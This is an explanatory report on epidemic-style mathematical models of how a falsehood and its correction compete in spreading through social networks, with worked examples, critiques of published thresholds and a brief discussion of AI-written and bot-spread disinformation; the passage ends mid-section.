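# Can corrections contain AI-generated disinformation? What competing-rumour models predict and what the evidence shows

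## What is a competing-rumour model, and what would count as containing a falsehood?

A competing-rumour model describes mathematically how two messages spread through the same population and hinder each other. In this report, one message is false and the other corrects it. *The SIS Competition Model for Conflicting Rumors* (2026) gives fake news and its corrections as its first example of such a pair. Krishna, Shirado and colleagues (2026) call these pairs "duelling contagions" in *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information*. The mathematics comes from the study of epidemics, because people pass on a message somewhat as they pass on a virus. How far a message will spread can be calculated from how often people meet and how readily they pass it on.

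Here, "falsehood" means the false message and "correction" means the truthful message that answers it. Disinformation is a falsehood that someone spreads to mislead people. The models don't include motive, so the same equations describe an honest mistake and a planned campaign. A two-message model adds a rival message to a one-message model, so this section starts with the one-message model.

### Ignorants, spreaders and stiflers

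Most later work on rumours goes back to *Epidemics and Rumours*, a short note by the statisticians Daley and Kendall (1964) that compared the spread of information to the spread of infection. They correctly warned that rumours might not behave like epidemics, even in broad outline.

Daley and Kendall's model sorts people into three groups. Ignorants have not heard the message, spreaders are passing it on, and stiflers have heard it but do not pass it on. *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models* (Lebensztayn and Rodriguez, 2025) describes how people meet in pairs at random and change groups. A spreader who meets an ignorant turns the ignorant into a spreader. When two spreaders meet, each learns that the news is old and both become stiflers. A spreader who meets a stifler also becomes a stifler. Maki and Thompson later simplified this by giving each contact a direction,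 as in a phone call, so that when one spreader calls another, only the caller stops.

Unlike a patient with a disease, who recovers in his own time whoever he meets, a spreader in these models stops only after meeting someone who already knows the rumour. Almost nobody knows it at the start, so almost nothing can stop the first few spreaders, and the rumour has no threshold to clear before it takes off. Even so, in both models, about 20.3% of a large population never hear the rumour, and 30.7% are spreading it at the peak.

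*Moderate deviations for the Maki–Thompson rumour model* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the equation behind the 20.3%, x·e^(2(1−x)) = 1, where x is the share of people who never hear the rumour. It also gives the chance that the rumour stops after reaching only one other person. If n people haven't heard it at the start, that chance is 1/n², or one in a million when n is 1,000.

### The equations for one message

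Real people also get bored without any prompting. Nekovee, Moreno and colleagues (2008), in *Theory of rumour spreading in complex social networks*, added that to the Maki–Thompson rules and placed the whole process on a network, where people can contact only those they are connected to. For a network in which everyone has about the same number of connections, write i, s and r for the shares of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers. The equations are then:

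$$\frac{di}{dt} = -\lambda k\, i s$$

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \lambda k\, i s - \alpha k\, s(s+r) - \delta s$$

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \alpha k\, s(s+r) + \delta s$$

The average degree k is the mean number of connections per person. The transmission rate λ measures how readily contact with a spreader turns an ignorant into a spreader. With two messages there are two such rates, λF for the falsehood and λC for the correction. The term λk·i·s is the rate at which people hear the message and become spreaders, and it is largest when there are many ignorants and many spreaders. The second term, governed by the stifling rate α, describes spreaders who give up after meeting people who already know the message, whose share is s + r. The last term describes forgetting, in which spreaders lose interest by themselves at rate δ, so they would spread for an average time of 1/δ if nothing else stopped them. *The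 Maki–Thompson Model with Spontaneous Stifling on Symmetric Networks* (Garcia, Luiz and Machado, 2025) allows the time until a spreader loses interest to follow any distribution, which is more realistic but harder to work with.

The threshold drops out of the second equation. Early on, i is nearly 1 and s + r is nearly 0, so the stifling term is negligible and the equation shrinks to ds/dt ≈ (λk − δ)s. The number of spreaders grows only if

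$$\frac{\lambda k}{\delta} > 1$$

The left side is the reproduction number, which is the number of new spreaders that one spreader creates in a population that has not heard the message. Stifling, where people quit spreading a rumour because others already know it, does not appear in this number because it cannot stop a rumour that hardly anyone knows yet.

Stifling does affect where things end. The final size R is the share of the population that has heard the message by the time nobody spreads it any more, and it satisfies

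$$R = 1 - e^{-\varepsilon R}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{(\alpha+\lambda)k}{\delta+\alpha k}$$

In an illustrative case, everyone has 10 connections, λ is 0.2 per day, α is 0.1 per day, and δ is 1 per day, so people lose interest after about a day. The reproduction number is 0.2 × 10 / 1 = 2, so the message spreads. ε is 3/2, and solving the equation gives R ≈ 0.58, so about 58% of people eventually hear the message. If α is zero, the reproduction number is still 2, but the final size rises to 80%. With 4 connections each, the reproduction number falls to 0.8 and the message dies out whatever α is. The results are calculated from the equations and are not a published finding.

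If there is no forgetting (δ = 0), k cancels out of ε, and the final size does not depend on the number of connections. If λ = α as well, ε is 2 and R is 79.7%, as in the Maki–Thompson model. Above the threshold, an outbreak is possible but not certain. In the example, a single first spreader has a one-in-three chance of losing interest before telling anybody. By the standard calculation for branching chains in a well-mixed population, about half of all such messages die out early. The equations don't capture this because they track only averages.

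### What the averages leave out

Three equations can replace a simulation of every person because they treat each person as meeting the population average. This is called the mean-field approximation. *Accuracy of Mean-Field Theory for Dynamics on Real-World Networks* (Gleeson, Melnik and colleagues, 2010) lists three things it ignores. The first is clustering, meaning that your friends tend to know each other. The second is community structure. The third is that neighbours' states are correlated. For example, someone who has just heard a rumour has at least one neighbour who knows it, the person who passed it on.

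That last omission, repeated contact with people who already know, can make the prediction badly wrong. If everyone is in a ring with two neighbours each, λ = α and there is no forgetting, the equations above give a final size of 80%. Díaz Bacca, Rodriguez and Rúa-Alvarez (2025), in *The optimal degree for maximizing rumor spreading on a ring lattice*, showed that on a large ring the rumour actually reaches four people on average, including the one who started it. A new spreader on the ring has one neighbour who already knows and usually one who doesn't. Each is equally likely to be the next contact, so the chain has an even chance of stopping at every step.

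Real social networks are not rings, and the same study found that the 80% comes back once the number of neighbours grows roughly with the logarithm of the population. *Extinction, Survival and Fluctuations for the Spatial Maki–Thompson Model on Infinite Graphs* (De Araújo, Machado and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the rumour always dies on any regular network that grows like a line, because informed people act as local barriers. On grids of two or more dimensions, it can go on for ever if stifling is weak enough. Zanette's *Dynamics of rumor propagation on small-world networks* studied clustered networks with some random long-range links. With few such links the rumour stays near its source, but past a certain point it reaches a sizeable fraction of the population.

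Mean-field equations are probably fairly accurate for ordinary social networks when people are well connected. Gleeson and colleagues compared mean-field predictions with simulations on 21 real networks. For a model of oscillators falling into step, the prediction was very good on a Facebook network averaging 102 connections per person and very poor on the US power grid, which has fewer than three per node. The best guide to accuracy was how many connections a node's neighbours have. They did not test a rumour model, but *Unifying Markov Chain Approach for Disease and Rumor Spreading in Complex Networks* (2016) identifies the link between neighbours' states as a possible major source of error. According to the tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014), mean-field results are reasonable for well-connected networks when the system is far from any tipping point. That condition excludes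 the situation that matters most to anyone trying to stop a falsehood from taking off.

The models leave out the order of posts in a feed for a different reason. They treat every connection as a contact, but on a platform a post can appear in a feed below the point where the reader stops scrolling. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same Reddit posts in different orders. Moving a post from the top to ranks 6–10 cut its odds of engagement by about 40% but did not change how trustworthy people thought it was. Few participants named position as a reason for their choices.

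Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, simulated how often users see the messages that arrive in their feeds. On their Twitter-like platform with a chronological feed, over 90% of messages were never seen by anyone. On average, each of the others reached 987 feeds and was seen by 43 users. When the feed was ranked by popularity, these averages were 921 feeds and 180 users, so a single value of λ cannot be right for both feeds.

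The Twitter study *How Visibility and Divided Attention Constrain Social Contagion* (2012) found that highly connected users are less likely to pass on any given tweet, because their attention is split among more tweets. If so, λ falls as k rises, and doubling everyone's connections does not double the reproduction number.

### Three meanings of containment

"Contained" can mean that the falsehood dies out, that it ends with a smaller share of the population than it otherwise would, or that its peak is lower. People switch between these meanings, though an outcome can easily meet one and not another.

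In the models above, every rumour eventually dies out, including the one that has reached 80% of the population, so the useful criterion is that the falsehood never takes off, meaning its reproduction number is below 1. In models where people can take up a message again after dropping it, a falsehood can persist indefinitely, so driving it to extinction is a real achievement even after it has spread. On the infinite grids of de Araújo and colleagues, a rumour can survive forever even though every fixed neighbourhood is eventually free of spreaders, because it keeps moving to new areas.

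The other two can point in opposite directions. In the network where each person has 10 connections, suppose the platform hides share counts. People are a little less keen to pass on a post that doesn't look popular, so λ drops from 0.2 to 0.16. But they also stop noticing that everybody has already seen it, so α drops from 0.1 to zero. For comparison, suppose the platform instead makes it very plain that a post is old news, which raises α to 0.4 and leaves λ at 0.2. Both changes are hypothetical, and all the figures are calculated from the equations of Nekovee and colleagues.

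| Case | Reproduction number | Peak share spreading | Final share who heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.0 | 9.5% | 58% |
| Share counts hidden | 1.6 | 8.1% | 64% |
| Old news made obvious | 2.0 | 4.4% | 31% |

Hiding the counts lowers the peak but increases the number of people who eventually hear the falsehood, so a platform that reported only the peak could truthfully claim success. Making old news obvious halves the peak and nearly halves the final share, but it does nothing to contain the falsehood in the first sense because it doesn't change the reproduction number.

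Which meaning matters depends on the harm. For a false claim about a vaccine, the final share is probably the best measure of the three, since each person who hears it may act on it. For a rumour that starts a bank run, the peak may matter more. Timing is a separate question, because halving every rate in the equations leaves the peak and the final share unchanged but doubles the time taken to reach them. That delay matters a lot in the week before an election and perhaps not at all otherwise. Krishna and colleagues track time to peak alongside the final proportion of people holding each message.

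All of these measures count people who heard or passed on a message, whether or not they believed it. The stiflers include people who thought the falsehood was nonsense from the start.

### Written by AI, or spread by machines

None of the equations has a term for who wrote the message. "AI-generated disinformation" can mean false content written by AI, or false content spread by automated accounts, which are social media accounts run by software, whether or not AI writes their posts. These two things enter the model in different places. Either can occur without the other, as when a person posts a chatbot's invented news story or a simple script reposts a human-written lie ten thousand times. A campaign can also combine them by using software that writes and publishes its own posts.

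AI authorship would raise λF if the text is more convincing or better fitted to its readers, and it would increase the number of different falsehoods in circulation, since writing another one takes almost no effort. Automation can add thousands of spreaders on the first day and give them unusual numbers of connections. It can also remove the two ways in which spreaders stop, because software can be set to keep posting however long it has been running and however many people have already heard the falsehood. An account with α = 0 and δ = 0 is a permanent spreader. Until somebody removes every such account, the share of spreaders cannot reach zero, so the falsehood cannot die out and the final-size formula above does not apply.

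## How does a model with one rumour and one correction work?

The published result that a higher average degree strengthens a falsehood comes from the 2SIH2R model of Wang, Qing, Chai and Ni (2021). The model divides a closed population, which nobody joins or leaves, into two kinds of spreader (2S), ignorants (I), hesitants (H) and two kinds of stifler (2R). One kind of spreader passes on the falsehood, which the paper calls the rumour, and the other passes on the correction, which it calls the truth. Each message has its own stiflers.

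### Six groups and the moves between them

When ignorants meet someone spreading the falsehood, some start spreading it, some hesitate, and others ignore it and immediately become rumour stiflers. Some of the hesitants later start spreading the correction. A discernment rate represents how good people are at recognising a falsehood.

The two camps compete through confrontation, and a higher confrontation rate hinders the rumour. People also stop spreading through stifling and forgetting, as in the one-message model of Nekovee and colleagues. Rumour stiflers, who know the rumour but no longer spread it, can switch to the truth.

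*Analysis of the effectiveness of the truth-spreading strategy for inhibiting rumors* (2017) set out a general model of a rumour and the truth competing on a social network. It gave each message its own set of connections, since the people who tell you a rumour may not be the people who would tell you that it is false. Wang, Qing and colleagues were wrong to write later that earlier research had not covered the spread of the truth.

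### The equations

In a closely related model, each move between groups has its own term, which makes it easy to see how such rules become equations. Hasan, Polin and colleagues (2025), in *I2E2S2R Rumor Spreading Model in Homogeneous Network with Hesitating and Forgetting Mechanisms*, split the hesitants into one group for each message, making seven groups in total. They justified the hesitating stage by saying that no existing work on two simultaneous rumours had one, but the 2SIH2R model had included hesitants four years earlier.

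Write i for the share of ignorants, h for hesitants, s for spreaders and r for stiflers, with F for the falsehood and C for the correction. As before, k is the average degree, λ the transmission rate, α the stifling rate and δ the forgetting rate. The three equations for the falsehood are:

$$\frac{dh_F}{dt} = \lambda_F k\, i s_F - (\tau_F+\mu_F+\nu)h_F - \sigma k\, h_F s_C$$

$$\frac{ds_F}{dt} = \tau_F h_F - (\delta_F+\nu)s_F - \alpha_F k\, s_F r_F - \gamma k\, s_F s_C$$

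$$\frac{dr_F}{dt} = \mu_F h_F + \beta_F k\, i s_F + \alpha_F k\, s_F r_F - \psi k\, r_F s_C - \nu r_F$$

An ignorant who meets a spreader of the falsehood either hesitates or, at rate β, distrusts it and immediately becomes a stifler. Hesitants become spreaders at rate τ or decide against spreading the falsehood at rate μ. Spreaders stop at rate α when they meet stiflers and at rate δ because they forget. People leave the network at rate ν, and newcomers replace them.

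The terms containing s_C show what the correction does. People spreading it win over hesitants at rate σ, spreaders of the falsehood at rate γ and its stiflers at rate ψ. All of these converts turn up in the equations for the correction:

$$\frac{dh_C}{dt} = k\, s_C(\lambda_C i + \sigma h_F + \gamma s_F + \psi r_F) - (\tau_C+\mu_C+\nu)h_C$$

$$\frac{ds_C}{dt} = \tau_C h_C - (\delta_C+\nu)s_C - \alpha_C k\, s_C r_C$$

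$$\frac{dr_C}{dt} = \mu_C h_C + \beta_C k\, i s_C + \alpha_C k\, s_C r_C - \nu r_C$$

Even converts hesitate before they spread the correction. One more equation covers the ignorants:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \nu + \delta_F s_F + \delta_C s_C - k\, i\left[(\lambda_F+\beta_F)s_F + (\lambda_C+\beta_C)s_C\right] - \nu i$$

In this model, a spreader who forgets becomes an ignorant again and can hear the same falsehood as if for the first time, whereas in the model of Nekovee and colleagues, the spreader permanently becomes a stifler.

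The model assumes that people convert in only one direction. Three terms move people from the falsehood to the correction and none moves them back, so someone who has taken up the correction can return to the falsehood only by forgetting everything first. Hasan and colleagues found in their simulations that diverting people from a rumour to accurate information reduces the rumour's spread, but the one-way assumption made any other result very unlikely. The drift of rumour stiflers in the 2SIH2R model also favours the correction. By contrast, *Analysis of the effectiveness of the truth-spreading strategy for inhibiting rumors* lets the rumour influence people who believe the truth as well as the reverse.

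### Two reproduction numbers

Modellers usually use the next-generation method from epidemiology to find out whether a message will spread. *Mathematical epidemiology* (Brauer, 2017) describes the method. You list the groups that carry the infection and build a table in which each entry is the expected number of new cases that a person in one group causes in another while almost everybody is still uninfected. The table's largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number, roughly the factor by which cases multiply from one generation to the next.

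With two competing strains of a disease, the table can split into separate blocks, and each strain then has a reproduction number of its own. This happens in the model of Hasan and colleagues. The conversion terms vanish at the start because hardly anyone has heard the falsehood yet, so there is nobody to convert. For the falsehood the result is

$$R_F = \frac{k\lambda_F}{\delta_F+\nu}\times\frac{\tau_F}{\tau_F+\mu_F+\nu}$$

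and the formula for the correction is the same with C in place of F. The first fraction is the number of people whom one spreader sets hesitating before he stops. The second is the share of those people who go on to spread the message. Stifling is missing for the same reason as in the one-message model.

Hasan and colleagues take the larger of the two numbers as the reproduction number of the whole system. They prove that if it is below 1, both messages die out from any starting point. If it is above 1, at least one message spreads, but you can't tell which from this number alone. For example, it is 1.8 whether the falsehood is at 1.8 and the correction at 0.9 or the other way round.

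Even the two separate numbers describe a population that has heard neither message, whereas many people have usually heard the falsehood by the time a correction appears. An illustrative calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that everyone has 10 connections, λF is 0.3 per day and λC is 0.15 per day. For both messages, hesitants decide to spread at a rate of 0.6 per day and decide against it at 0.3, while spreaders forget at 0.9. Newcomers replace a tenth of the population each day, which is unrealistically fast but keeps the arithmetic simple. The calculation also assumes that nobody distrusts a message on first hearing it or stops spreading it because they meet stiflers.

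The reproduction numbers are then 1.8 for the falsehood and 0.9 for the correction, so the correction would die out if it were alone. Without a correction, the falsehood settles at a level where about 56% of people are ignorant of it at any one time and the other 44% are hesitating over it, are spreading it or have dropped it. If the correction is introduced at that point, how well it spreads depends on how readily those 44% take it up. The table sets σ, γ and ψ equal to one another at three different values.

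| Rate at which people who know the falsehood take up the correction | New correction spreaders per correction spreader, once the falsehood has settled |
|---|---|
| 0.075 (half as readily as ignorants) | 0.7 |
| 0.15 (as readily as ignorants) | 0.9 |
| 0.3 (twice as readily as ignorants) | 1.3 |

The published thresholds are identical in all three rows, yet the correction spreads only in the last. A debunking post may well interest people more if they have already seen the claim it debunks, in which case the correction can persist by spreading among people who have seen the falsehood. But it can't eliminate the falsehood, because if the falsehood disappeared, the correction would lose the people it depends on and fade out too. The falsehood, with its reproduction number of 1.8, could then start spreading again among newcomers. In the terms set out earlier, this correction can contain the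 falsehood by reducing its share, but not by making it die out. These figures are calculated from the equations of Hasan and colleagues, who did not publish the figures themselves.

### What goes wrong in the 2SIH2R thresholds

Wang, Qing and colleagues derived a joint condition for the rumour and the correction. Like the larger of two reproduction numbers, it determines whether either message spreads but not which one wins, so it can't be used to predict whether a correction would contain a falsehood.

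Their threshold for the rumour alone has a more basic problem. At the model's default settings it is about −0.20. A transmission rate can't be negative, so this threshold implies that every rumour spreads, even one with a transmission rate of zero. But at a rate of zero, the first spreader tells nobody and eventually forgets, so the rumour dies out. As long as people forget, a correct threshold has to be positive.

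The derivation goes wrong when it sets the number of truth spreaders to zero. In the model, that number can't stay at zero while the rumour is spreading, because people keep hesitating and hesitants keep turning into truth spreaders. The next-generation method guards against this kind of mistake by requiring that a disease-free population stay disease-free, a condition restated in *The Basic Reproduction Number for Petri Net Models* (Reckell, Sterner and Jevtić, 2025). If the truth is treated as one of the two infections, a population with hesitants but no truth spreaders doesn't meet this condition.

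We can count how many new spreaders one spreader creates before stopping, starting from a population in which everyone is ignorant. At the default settings, this gives about 52.6 new spreaders per rumour spreader and 56 per truth spreader. Both figures were calculated for this report and are not results from the paper.

The rumour spreads at the default settings, as Wang, Qing and colleagues concluded. It does so because its reproduction number is more than fifty times the critical value of 1. This number is proportional to the average degree, so it would fall below 1 only if the average degree fell from 8 to about 0.15, at which point most people would have no connections. Any realistic change in degree therefore leaves both messages well above the threshold and can change only how far and how fast they spread.

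Chance hardly matters either. With numbers this high, each message has only about a one-in-fifty chance of dying out early, according to the standard calculation for branching chains. A falsehood at the default settings is almost certain to take off, so the simulations are of little use for studying how to stop one at the start.

The figure of 52.6 is also impossible on a network where everyone has 8 connections. A newly recruited spreader could recruit at most 7 others, since one of the 8 neighbours is the person who passed the message on. The figure is this large because a spreader in the mean-field equations never runs out of new people to tell. Spreaders in a real network soon run out, and they do so sooner the more readily they pass the message on. At the default settings, the equations therefore greatly exaggerate early growth for both messages.

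### What the simulations found

Wang, Qing and colleagues simulated a population of 100,000 people with an average of eight connections each. Each message began with one spreader. They varied the settings to see how the rumour's influence changed.

Higher discernment and confrontation rates both reduced the rumour's final size. This follows fairly directly from the rules, because discernment removes people who would otherwise have spread the rumour, and confrontation stops some spreaders who come into contact with the truth. Rumour stiflers also drift to the truth, which shrinks the group counted towards the rumour at the end, but this happens too late to prevent anyone from hearing it.

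In a better-connected network, with a higher average degree, the rumour had a greater influence but ended sooner. This result is less obvious because more connections speed up both messages, and the default settings give the truth a slightly higher reproduction number than the rumour, so one might expect the truth to gain at least as much. Hasan and colleagues also report that rumours spread faster when the degree is higher.

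Hasan and colleagues assume that the falsehood has been spreading for a while before the correction appears, whereas the 2SIH2R model starts both messages together, with one spreader each. Starting together favours the correction. With the illustrative settings from the previous calculation, but with λC raised to 0.3 so that the two messages are equally contagious, the number of people spreading the falsehood doubles about every two days at first. A correction that starts six days later with the same initial number of spreaders will have about one-eighth as many spreaders as the falsehood for as long as both messages are rare.

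### Stiflers are not believers

In the 2SIH2R model, 27.9% of the ignorants whom a rumour spreader contacts hear the rumour, ignore it and immediately become rumour stiflers. These people never passed it on, and many of them presumably never believed it. The model counts them together with people who spread the rumour and later lost interest, so the rumour's final size measures how many people heard it and didn't switch to the truth, not how many believed it.

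Comparing final sizes in the simulations can therefore misrepresent an intervention's effect on belief. Suppose a media-literacy campaign makes people more likely to dismiss a falsehood as soon as they see it. Fewer people will spread it, so fewer will hear it, and the final size, which is the number of rumour stiflers, will probably fall. But a larger share of the stiflers will be people who dismissed the falsehood, so the number of believers will fall by more than the final size does. Comparing final sizes would then understate how well the campaign worked. The same comparison would overstate the effect on belief of an intervention that made people quieter without making them more sceptical, such as hiding the share button.

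The stiflers in Hasan and colleagues' model are also a mix of people who distrusted the falsehood at once, people who thought it over and decided against spreading it, and people who spread it until they met others who had stopped. If β were half as large as λ, a third of the people who reacted to a spreader would have dismissed the falsehood immediately.

Other modellers have dealt with this by changing the groups. *Immunization against the Spread of Rumors in Homogenous Networks* divides stiflers into people who lose interest without knowing whether the rumour is true and people who see that it is false and oppose it. The second group works like a vaccinated population. *Analysis of the effectiveness of the truth-spreading strategy for inhibiting rumors* drops stiflers and sorts people by whether they believe the rumour, the truth or neither. This counts believers directly, but it leaves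 out people who believe a falsehood and keep it to themselves, because every believer in this model can influence others. To track a falsehood's reach separately from its persuasiveness, a model would need to distinguish believers from doubters and people who speak from people who stay silent. That could easily require more than ten groups, with a rate to estimate for each move between them.

### Rates without data

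Wang, Qing and colleagues used no real data and chose the discernment and confrontation rates themselves. Their simulations show how the model behaves, and the direction of an effect may well carry over to real networks if the model's rules are roughly right. The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. The simulations can't be used to estimate how much discernment a real population has, or how much it would need to hold a falsehood to, say, a tenth of its members.

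Chen and Wang (2020), in *Rumor spreading model considering rumor credibility, correlation and crowd classification*, built a model of a single rumour and checked it against a real rumour dataset from Twitter. The model separates radical people from steady ones and accounts for how credible the rumour is and how relevant it is to people's lives. This check can't confirm every rule, since several sets of rules may fit the same curve, but it can show when a model makes rumours grow far too fast.

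Rates measured where a disease spreads unusually easily can overstate its spread in the whole population, as Brauer's account of the SARS epidemic of 2002–3 shows. Early estimates put the reproduction number between 2.2 and 3.6, based on data from hospitals and crowded apartment blocks, where the disease spread much more easily than elsewhere. Those values would have meant at least 30,000 cases in China in the first four months, but fewer than 800 were reported. Brauer suggests that the average for the whole population was perhaps between 1.2 and 1.6. Estimating λF from posts that went viral and then applying it to all posts would be the equivalent mistake with rumours.

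## When do the models say the correction wins?

Each model's condition for containing a falsehood shows which quantities matter, even without measured rates. The conditions differ a lot, mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about how people change their minds.

### One message drives out the other

Start with simple rules. People hold at most one message at a time and pass it on for as long as they hold it. Eventually they forget it, and then they can take up either message. Write f and c for the shares of people holding the falsehood and the correction. If everyone has k connections, then

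$$\frac{df}{dt} = \lambda_F k\, f(1-f-c) - \delta_F f$$

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \lambda_C k\, c(1-f-c) - \delta_C c$$

The reproduction numbers are R_F = λF·k/δF and R_C = λC·k/δC. The falsehood holds steady only while the share of people with neither message, 1 − f − c, equals 1/R_F, and the correction holds steady only while that share equals 1/R_C. If the two reproduction numbers differ, the share can't equal both, so at least one message has to disappear.

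*Winner Takes All* (Prakash, Beutel and colleagues, 2012) gives an example that can be read as a correction with a reproduction number of 6 competing against a falsehood with a reproduction number of 4. Without a rival, the falsehood would settle at 75% of the population. With both in circulation, the correction settles at 83%, which leaves only 17% of people open to the falsehood. Each person spreading the falsehood then creates 4 × 0.17, or about 0.7, new spreaders before forgetting it, so the falsehood dies out. A head start for the falsehood only delays this. Ecologists call the same outcome competitive exclusion when two species compete for the same niche.

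Prakash and colleagues proved that this happens on any connected network. On an irregular network, the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections replaces k. It measures how easily something can spread through the network. Both messages use the same network, so this number multiplies both strengths equally and doesn't affect which is larger. The message with the higher ratio of transmission to forgetting wins, provided that its own reproduction number is above 1.

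The proof assumes that people can catch a message again after forgetting it, hold only one message at a time, and respond to any given message as everyone else does. It doesn't require the messages to start with equal shares. Santos, Moura and Xavier (2013), in *Epidemics in Multipartite Networks*, reached the same result for a family of regular networks without assuming that neighbours' states are independent, so exclusion isn't just a by-product of the mean-field approximation.

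The real-world evidence is thin. Prakash and colleagues pointed to search data showing Facebook overtaking MySpace and interest in MySpace falling close to zero. The data fit the theorem, but they also fit many other explanations of why one website beat another, and people don't adopt a fact-check the way they join a social network.

The assumption most likely to fail for corrections is that both messages spread over the same network. People who pass on a falsehood may follow different accounts from people who pass on fact-checks. *May the Best Meme Win!* (2013) showed that when two messages travel over different links, the one with the smaller eigenvalue can end up with a much larger share of the population.

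Ye, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Competitive epidemic networks with multiple survival-of-the-fittest outcomes*, proved that for almost any network carrying one message, you can construct a network for a competing message such that either can win, depending on how widely each has spread at the start. In their smallest example, the two messages, treated here as a correction and a falsehood, spread in two towns. The falsehood passes very readily from the first town to the second and hardly at all in the other direction. The correction wins if it starts with 10% of each town and the falsehood with 5%, but the falsehood wins if they start with 9% and 6%.

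In this example, the correction dies out even though it starts with 50% more people than the falsehood and has a higher reproduction number (5.2 against 4.9, calculated here from the published rates). When Ye and colleagues made one message spread and fade 20% faster, which leaves its reproduction number unchanged, it won from more starting positions. They also applied their construction to commuting patterns among 107 Italian provinces.

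*Dynamics of competing ideas in complex social systems* (2011) found that, on networks where a few people have far more connections than everyone else, competition can end in either plain exclusion or "founder control", where the outcome depends on starting positions. The winner-takes-all theorem may therefore not apply to a correction that reaches people by different routes from the falsehood.

### Beliefs that people rarely give up

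Forgetting matters a lot in those models because it keeps returning people to a neutral state, where both messages can compete for them again. *The SIS Competition Model for Conflicting Rumors*, by Takiguchi and Nemoto, drops the neutral state. SIS stands for susceptible-infected-susceptible, the epidemiologist's label for a disease that people can catch again. In this model, everyone supports either the falsehood or the correction and is either spreading it or keeping quiet. Spreaders lose interest and fall silent, but they keep their opinion. A silent person who hears a message may start spreading it, changing sides first if necessary.

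This gives four reproduction numbers instead of two:

- R_F is the number of new spreaders that one spreader of the falsehood creates among people who already believe it.
- R_C is the same number for the correction among its own supporters.
- R_F→C is the number of new spreaders that one spreader of the correction creates among believers in the falsehood.
- R_C→F is the number that one spreader of the falsehood creates among supporters of the correction.

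The correction can hold the whole population only if R_C > 1, so that it keeps circulating among people who already agree with it, and R_C > R_C→F. When only the correction is left, the silent share of the population settles at 1/R_C, so a lone spreader of the falsehood makes R_C→F/R_C converts. If that number is below 1, the falsehood can't return. The falsehood's popularity among its own believers, R_F, doesn't matter here because there are no believers left.

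The same two conditions, with the roles reversed, apply to the falsehood. If both messages meet their conditions, either can take over the population, depending on their starting shares.

The two messages can coexist only if people on each side are more likely to change sides and spread the opposing message than to spread their own, which means that R_F→C is above R_F and R_C→F is above R_C. This can happen when a correction is dull to people who already agree with it. People who never believed that a vaccine contains a microchip have little reason to share an article saying that it doesn't, while a believer may find the article startling enough to pass on. Such a correction depends on the falsehood to spread, as in the earlier calculation from Hasan and colleagues' equations.

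Takiguchi and Nemoto also found that a correction can circulate more when it is less contagious among its own supporters. This does not mean that corrections should be dull. The table below uses their settings of R_F = 1.5, R_F→C = 1.7 and R_C→F = 0.8, and assumes that people lose interest in both messages at the same rate. The shares are calculated from the model's equations and are not published figures.

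| R_C, the correction's reproduction number among its own supporters | Share spreading the correction in the end | Share believing the falsehood in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3% | 63% |
| 0.7 | 1.6% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 0% | at most 12.5% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0% |

As R_C rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of believers keeps falling, and the correction circulates less only because fewer people are left to convert. At 0.9 both messages stop circulating, but some people still silently believe the falsehood. The last believers disappear only when R_C exceeds 1, however good the correction is at converting people. A correction with R_C = 0.5 therefore helps if containment means reducing the falsehood's final share, but if it means that nobody believes the falsehood any more, the correction has to interest people who already know the truth.

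Most people don't change sides easily, so Takiguchi and Nemoto also worked out what happens when conversion is rare. The two messages then can't coexist in their model, and the correction wins only if it starts with more than a critical share of the population. In their example, R_C is 3.6 and R_F is 3.5, but the falsehood converts people twice as readily as the correction does. The critical share is about 56.6%, so a correction that starts with 57% takes over the whole population, while one that starts with 56% dies out.

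The falsehood's advantage in conversion accounts for part of this, but a correction can lose even without that disadvantage. If R_C is 5, R_F is 2.5, and the correction is twice as good at converting opponents, their formula gives a critical share of 28%. The correction is better on both measures, but it still loses if fewer than 28% of people support it at the start.

Nobody in this model prefers to be in the majority, but the larger camp has an advantage because a smaller fraction of its supporters are silent, and only silent people can change sides. As long as a message keeps circulating, its silent supporters make up a fixed share of the population, 1/R, where R is the reproduction number. With an R of 3.6, that share is about 28%, which is fewer than half of the supporters of a message backed by 60% of people, but about four in five supporters of one backed by 35%. The smaller camp therefore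 shrinks, which leaves an even larger fraction of it open to conversion.

The model takes a long time to produce a winner. In the 56.6% example, a lead over the critical share takes about 165 times the length of a typical spell of spreading to double. If people post about a subject for a day before losing interest, doubling takes more than five months. The eventual winner could matter for a long-running dispute about vaccines, but it is close to irrelevant for a fabricated story in the last week of an election campaign. The model also leaves out undecided people, so it describes a new falsehood poorly. The authors list adding them as future work.

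### Holding both messages at once

Every model so far lets a person hold only one message. Di Ciocco, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation and frustration in the co-propagation of conflicting rumors on networks*, allow people to believe both. In their model you take up a message only if enough of your neighbours hold it, and neighbours who hold the opposing message can count too, because an argument draws attention to both sides. Suppose you have five neighbours and a message needs a score of 60% to persuade you. Three of them hold the falsehood and two hold the correction, with one neighbour holding both. If the messages are unrelated, the correction scores 40% and you don't take it up. If they are fully linked, it scores 100% and you do.

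In Di Ciocco and colleagues' model, a person who believes two contradictory messages eventually drops both and becomes a little harder to persuade of either. They simulated it on random networks of 100,000 people with an average of eight connections, and gave each message to 10% of people at the start. When the messages were weakly linked and people resolved the contradiction quickly, one message took over. When the messages were more strongly linked, most people ended up believing neither. When the link was very strong, both messages circulated indefinitely.

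In the second outcome, the falsehood and the correction both end with small shares, and people have become more sceptical of everything. In the first, the message that gets slightly ahead by chance wins, because the two have identical properties in this model. To win reliably, the correction would need some advantage that the model doesn't contain.

### Checking instead of competing

In the models so far, corrections spread only when somebody passes them on, but people can also look things up. *Network Segregation in a Model of Misinformation and Fact-checking* (Tambuscio, Oliveira and colleagues, 2018) extends a 2015 model in which believers in a hoax sometimes check it for themselves, become fact-checkers and then spread the correction.

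Each person is unaware of the subject, a believer or a fact-checker. The hoax has a credibility between 0 and 1, written a here (the paper uses α, which already stands for stifling in the earlier equations). At each step, an unaware person with B believing neighbours and F fact-checking neighbours becomes a believer with probability

$$\beta\,\frac{B(1+a)}{B(1+a)+F(1-a)}$$

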